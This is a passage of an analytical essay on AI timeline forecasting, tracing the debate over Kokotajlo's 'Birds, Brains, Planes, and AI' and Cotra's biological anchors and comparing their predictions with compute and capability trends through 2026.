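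He also used flight as an example, but drew the opposite lesson to Kokotajlo's. He wrote that people had predicted heavier-than-air flight, but not that it would come in 1903. Two years earlier some of them still thought it was fifty years away, and others had announced it decades too soon. Kokotajlo's graph does not refute this, since he drew it more than a century later, knowing when flight had arrived. It shows that somebody in the 1890s could have made a fairly good forecast by comparing engines with bird muscle, but not that anybody did, and such a forecast could still have been ten or fifteen years out.

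Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky nevertheless agreed that engineers would take a different route from evolution, and that the brain's design was a bad guide to how hard that route would be. They judged the brain's efficiency by different standards. Kokotajlo thought it did a great deal for an organ that has to be small, use little energy and be quick to train, while Yudkowsky called it inefficient because it falls far short of what physics allows. By his figures, its computation uses about half a million times more energy than the theoretical minimum. Neurons are also so slow that the brain can fit only about 100 sequential steps into a quick act of perception, and has to do everything else in parallel. Computer chips can run billions of steps in sequence, which is much more efficient for some tasks.

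Kokotajlo wanted to give the lifetime anchor more weight, while Yudkowsky thought it repeated Moravec's mistake. Yudkowsky thought no better of the evolution anchor. In around 2006, somebody showed him a similar estimate of about 1e43 operations. He thought it absurdly high, because it was the computation needed to build a mind without any idea how minds work, and people's knowledge tends to grow. This supports Kokotajlo's use of evolution's total as a ceiling, but Yudkowsky would not have divided up the range below it.

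He also rejected Cotra's allowance for better algorithms. If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two or three years, he argued, then researchers with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times as much compute should have been able to match anything deep learning did in 2021, which he did not believe. In his view, new methods change what researchers can do at all, and a smooth yearly discount does not account for this.

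Yudkowsky did not give a date of his own in the essay. Astral Codex Ten noted that he had given the economist Bryan Caplan 50-50 odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. That date is close to Kokotajlo's median, which came from the kind of calculation that Yudkowsky thought worthless.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky defended Cotra in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He had already written in Cold Takes that he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people found in her method. He thought the method set a loose upper limit, because by the time anyone can afford the expensive route Cotra described, someone will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. Her figures could therefore be useful even if the first transformative model works quite differently.

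Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence and doubted that the compute-heavy route would work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to such a model would probably work, given enough compute and decades of further innovation. Later models could help settle this empirical disagreement.

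Yudkowsky had also remarked that Cotra's median fit Platt's law, the supposed pattern that AI is always forecast to be thirty years away. Karnofsky replied that his own median was forty years away, and that he knew several people who had read the same report and estimated fifteen years or less. He even thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 had done well, because if TAI arrived around 2060, the forecast would still have been much better than the common view that TAI was nowhere close.

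As for the 20 watts, Karnofsky said he would take energy seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more, and had begun to show insect-like abilities when it used about as much as an insect. He thought computation was the better measure, and that people could use it at least as intelligently as evolution had. Kokotajlo's case for the HBHL milestone also needs something like this assumption. But Karnofsky put the burden of proof on anyone who expected TAI soon, and saw no strong positive argument for expecting it. He could have accepted nearly all of Kokotajlo's essay and still expected TAI around 2060.

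Kokotajlo used the essay himself in the comments under Karnofsky's reply. A user called greghb, who had worked on tests for language models, argued that Cotra had paid too little attention to data. Researchers had plenty of text for training models to predict the next word, but nobody knew whether this training would teach a model everything it needed to be transformative. A model might predict the answers at the back of a physics textbook slightly better if it learned physics, but greghb doubted that this was happening and thought researchers had no good way to check.

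Kokotajlo answered that money can usually buy data. A company that spent $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend another $1 billion to pay 2,000 trained professionals $100,000 a year each to collect data for five years. He added that people become intelligent without much data. When greghb replied that evolution had already optimised the human brain before birth, Kokotajlo linked to his essay and wrote that most of that optimisation might be unnecessary, and that researchers could perhaps copy the rest by studying the brain.

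That answer works against the general point that brains are highly optimised, but greghb objected more specifically that an infant's brain can turn a lifetime of experience into general intelligence, while the neural networks in Cotra's model cannot do nearly as much with the same experience. Human learning therefore does not show that those networks can manage with little data. This objection comes close to meeting the first of Kokotajlo's two conditions, that X is necessary. On the second, greghb could say only that progress on data had been slow, and had not worked out what that implied for timelines.

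Karnofsky sided with greghb on most of these points. He expected that a network would need extensive training before it could learn as efficiently as a person. He was also unconvinced by Kokotajlo's suggestion that automating any one of many tasks might be enough for TAI. He asked why transformative events had been so rare in history if there were five or more such tasks. He still found Cotra's dates reasonable. He thought researchers would turn to data once compute was plentiful, and would have several decades to solve the problem.

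### The 2021 Review and the helicopter

Each year LessWrong users vote on which posts from an earlier year have lasting value. According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, 238 people voted on the posts of 2021. Users had nominated 452 of those posts, and 149 received at least one review. Kokotajlo's essay came 74th of the 149 (number 73 in the published list, which starts at 0). His "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", which asks what people could build with a trillion times more compute, came 8th, and his "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year forecast, came 9th. Yudkowsky's essay on biological timelines came 94th.

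Kokotajlo's own review of the bird essay appears to have been the only one. He still endorsed the essay, and was still amazed that he had picked out power-to-weight ratio as the key variable before seeing the data. His main regret was the helicopter he had imagined to show that very powerful engines would make flight easy. It was U-shaped, with a rotor on each tip, a smaller propeller for steering and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. Thomas Kwa pointed out in the comments that a low centre of gravity would not keep it upright, and Kokotajlo added a correction to the essay.

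The mistake is called the pendulum rocket fallacy, after the idea that a rocket with its engine at the top will hang from it like a pendulum. A pendulum swings back because it hangs from a fixed point, but a helicopter's rotors are attached to its body, so their thrust tilts with it. Gravity acts through the centre of mass, so it cannot turn the craft upright.

Kokotajlo wrote in his review that the example contradicted the point he had wanted to make, although he still thought the point was solid. He had chosen this craft because it seemed to need no insight, but it would have tipped over however strong its engines were. Extra power would have let it carry heavy stabilising equipment, but the builder would first have had to discover that it needed stabilising.

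## Whether events up to December 2026 bore it out

In Kokotajlo's dialogue, Shorty expected human-level AI within a few years of the HBHL milestone. If a training run of 1e24 FLOP counts as that milestone, developers reached it about a year after the essay appeared. Microsoft and Nvidia came close in October 2021 with Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters. In April 2022 Google described PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and had learned from 780 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so PaLM needed

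6 × 5.4e11 × 7.8e11 ≈ 2.5e24 FLOP

### Compute and size since 2021

By 2026, leading models used up to about a hundred times the lifetime figure, which was less than many outsiders had supposed. Kaplan (2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*) wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 1e26 FLOP. According to backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Anthropic counted all stages of training in this total. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, might still have used more, and took 3e26 FLOP as a working figure for Fable.

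Cotra stated her medians in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a comparison has to allow for six years of algorithmic progress. One common estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about sixfold. A run of 1e26 FLOP in 2026 would then be worth

1e26 × 3^6 ≈ 7e28 FLOP, or 1e26 × 6^6 ≈ 5e30 FLOP

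Both figures are well above Cotra's adjusted median for the lifetime anchor, 1e28. The higher one is about half her short-horizon median of 1e31, which a run of 3e26 would pass at the sixfold rate. Her medium-horizon median, 3e34, is at least 6,000 times either figure.

The conversion is rough, since doubling the yearly rate changes the answer 64-fold. Many new algorithms also help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In this example, the design makes a run of 1e20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 1e25 FLOP four times as efficient. A rate measured at one scale may therefore be wrong at another. Nobody has trained a model with 2020 algorithms and 5e30 FLOP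 to check whether it would match a 2026 model.

This pattern fits Kokotajlo's claim that a working design is easier to find when more of a key variable is available. Researchers with small computers would have had little reason to adopt a design that helps only in large networks.

The HBHL milestone also requires a network as large as a brain. If parameters correspond to synapses, nobody seems to have built one. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that the biggest network was a thousandth of the brain's size. Companies now rarely publish parameter counts, but *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* gives 6 trillion for xAI's Grok 5. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, guessed 10 trillion for Claude Mythos, based on how much memory the chips likely to run it have. With 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, a brain would still be 10 to 100 times larger than that. The commenter also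 thought Mythos used only about 800 billion of its parameters for each token.

Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined. Depending on how one defines them, the milestone either passed in 2022 or is still ahead. This makes his positive claim hard to refute and therefore less useful as a forecast.

### What AI could do by the end of 2026

AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog. This algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s.

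AI has also become much better at long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report on models' time horizons for the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and METR found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

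TAI by Cotra's definition has nevertheless not arrived. The world economy is not growing by 20 or 30% a year. Her definition assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable, so TAI could exist for a while before growth rose that much. But today's models' skill at proofs and programming does not establish that they could make the whole economy grow ten times faster, even if they were widely adopted.

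PaLM appeared more than four and a half years before December 2026. If the milestone depends on compute alone, Shorty's "few years" have roughly passed, and the rule predicted TAI too early. It did much better as a forecast of AI with what the dialogue called "strategically relevant skills", such as science.

Kokotajlo's comment of January 2021 implied about a 24% chance that TAI would need between 1e24 and 1e28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while Cotra gave her whole lifetime anchor 5%. The best models have probably passed that range without becoming transformative, which slightly favours Cotra. Giving the range 5% implies a 95% chance of this outcome, compared with 76% if the range is given 24%, a ratio of 1.25.

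### Is data efficiency still missing?

Kokotajlo used data efficiency as his example of a property X that might really hold AI back. Within months, data efficiency improved in one narrow area, Atari games. Ye and colleagues (2021) reported in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that EfficientZero's median score across 26 games was 109% of a human tester's. EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and uses it to plan ahead, performed about as well as DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari system, with one five-hundredth of the data.

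Language models still need far more text than children do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) reported that children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need three or four orders of magnitude more. The gap has probably grown since. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models use 450 billion parameters at a time and were trained on 60 tokens of text for each. That comes to 27 trillion tokens, or perhaps 200,000 times a child's 100 million words. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they learn dozens of languages and most of the sciences from this text, while children also learn from what they see and touch, but these differences can't easily account for so large a gap.

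So models still lack human data efficiency in training. In the good version of Kokotajlo's argument, TAI also requires that efficiency, and writing papers on AI theory is one example of work a slow learner could not do. But models that learn slowly can now do research at least as hard as that. The ones that produced the proofs in theoretical computer science were trained on far more text than any mathematician could read.

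However, mathematics suits such models unusually well. A computer can check proofs, so a model can train on huge numbers of problems with feedback on every attempt. Running a company doesn't allow this, because nobody can repeat it a million times to see which decisions worked. Data efficiency has therefore proved unnecessary for some work that people expected to require it, but it may still be necessary for TAI. The good version of the argument predicted that larger networks alone would not provide it, and so far they have not.

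### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument in June 2025, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent about a hundred hours building small tools with language models and found that the models did not improve with use as an employee would. He argued that people are valuable at work largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they go. A model may learn something during a session, but it loses it when the session ends. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next student, who has never played.

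In his 2022 Review comments, Kokotajlo complained that he usually could not tell from people's offhand remarks about the brain whether they had the bogus argument in mind or a better one. Patel's argument is clearly a better one. It explains that TAI would need continual learning because most office work depends on it, and it gives a reason to expect a delay, since Patel saw no obvious way to add this ability to existing models. He guessed that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by about 2032, a forecast of years rather than the decades mentioned in the argument about data efficiency.

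Patel shortened his AI timeline in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

A proof of VP ≠ VNP is evidence against the expected delay, though it does not show that a model can learn a job. AI that can do research of this quality might help find a method of continual learning or a way to manage without one, which would add AI researchers to Kokotajlo's list of ways to find a missing X. Patel's new dates still depend on success in mathematics carrying over to AI research, where experiments are slow and good ideas are harder to tell from bad ones.

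### What went wrong in Cotra's forecast

In a February 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander returned to Cotra's report and asked why a median of around 2050 no longer looked plausible. He relied on John Crox's 2025 assessment of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which updated Cotra's. Crox compared both forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Raw compute alone grew by that much, and better algorithms added another factor of three, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year.

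Cotra predicted spending and chip prices fairly well. Her main error was in algorithmic progress, which she assumed would be around 30% a year but was actually 200%. She had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and she had based her estimate on an easy image recognition task. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives 2030 for AGI.

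Alexander also found that the choice of anchors hardly mattered. The high and low ones cancel out, so the date barely moves if only the medium-horizon anchor remains. This doesn't answer Kokotajlo's complaint that Cotra gave the higher anchors too much weight. He wanted to move weight from the high anchors to the low ones, and removing both doesn't test that change.

A simple extrapolation starts from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in mid-2020 and assumes steady growth, without the slowdown that Cotra built in.

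| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | Reached at 3.6-fold yearly growth | Reached at 10.7-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime median, adjusted (1e28 FLOP) | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short-horizon median (1e31) | 2034 | 2028 |
| Midpoint of Kokotajlo's even spread (3e32) | 2037 | 2029 |
| Medium-horizon median (3e34) | 2040 | 2031 |
| Evolution median (1e41) | 2052 | 2038 |

At the faster pace, using Kokotajlo's midpoint instead of the medium-horizon median brings the date forward by two years, while correcting the growth rate brings the medium-horizon date forward by nine. His complaint about the weights was reasonable, but they were the smaller problem. The weights still matter for anyone forecasting from 2026, when two or three years are a large part of the time many forecasters think is left.

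Alexander considered the short-horizon anchor ruled out because models long ago mastered tasks that take people seconds, yet these models are still not AGI. That conclusion seems premature, because Cotra's horizon refers to how long feedback takes during training, and a model trained with quick feedback can still learn to do long tasks.

Cotra's results gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had explained part of the reason before Alexander did. He noted that the model used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress, which made its forecasts too confident.

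Yudkowsky's record was mixed. He was right in 2021 that Cotra's date was too late. But he had also suspected that GPT-style models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, and Alexander found that the scaling laws had mostly held. The nearest thing to a new paradigm came around 2024, with models that use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer.

### The dispute of December 2025

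In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that Open Philanthropy had let poorly founded long timelines control its funding. He used Cotra's report as his main example and invited people to prove him wrong. Less than a day later, on 21 December, a commenter linked to "Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI".

One participant asked Yudkowsky whether he valued Kokotajlo's later work on short timelines, since Kokotajlo had said in a 2022 talk, as the participant remembered it, that he stood on Cotra's shoulders. Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw his work as building on hers, and mentioned the median of about 2030 that he had got from her spreadsheet. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050, Kokotajlo should admit that he had started with an intuition and then looked for parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo did not think he had done that. He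 remembered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure, and he agreed that intuitions play a central part in such forecasts.

We can't tell from memory which came first, but older evidence suggests that Kokotajlo took Cotra's model seriously. Another participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* quoted an earlier comment in which he compared her framework to a climate model and urged everyone to base their timelines on some version of it. In the same comment, he said he thought she had overestimated the compute that TAI would need with 2020 algorithms, and he worried that the requirement would fall faster than she projected. Alexander later found the second problem to be her main error.

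The best answer to Yudkowsky is that a model that gives different dates for different inputs is still useful if people can measure the inputs later. At the pace of growth since 2020, the largest training runs would reach the short-horizon median in about 2028, which is closer to the 2031 that Kokotajlo's settings gave for this anchor than to Shah's 2041. This doesn't validate the anchor itself, which Yudkowsky mainly objected to.

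Karnofsky, whose median in 2021 had been around 2060, also joined the discussion. He now gave TAI more than a 50% chance by about 2031, and wrote that Kokotajlo had been more correct than he was in an earlier exchange. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, has superhuman AI arriving in 2027. One of the group described that date as roughly the most likely single year, not a confident prediction. In November 2025 Kokotajlo's own estimate was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

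One participant in the discussion, who kept to Cotra's definition of transformative AI, had changed their forecast less than others. Their median was about 2045, and they thought Cotra's original date of around 2050 was still reasonable.
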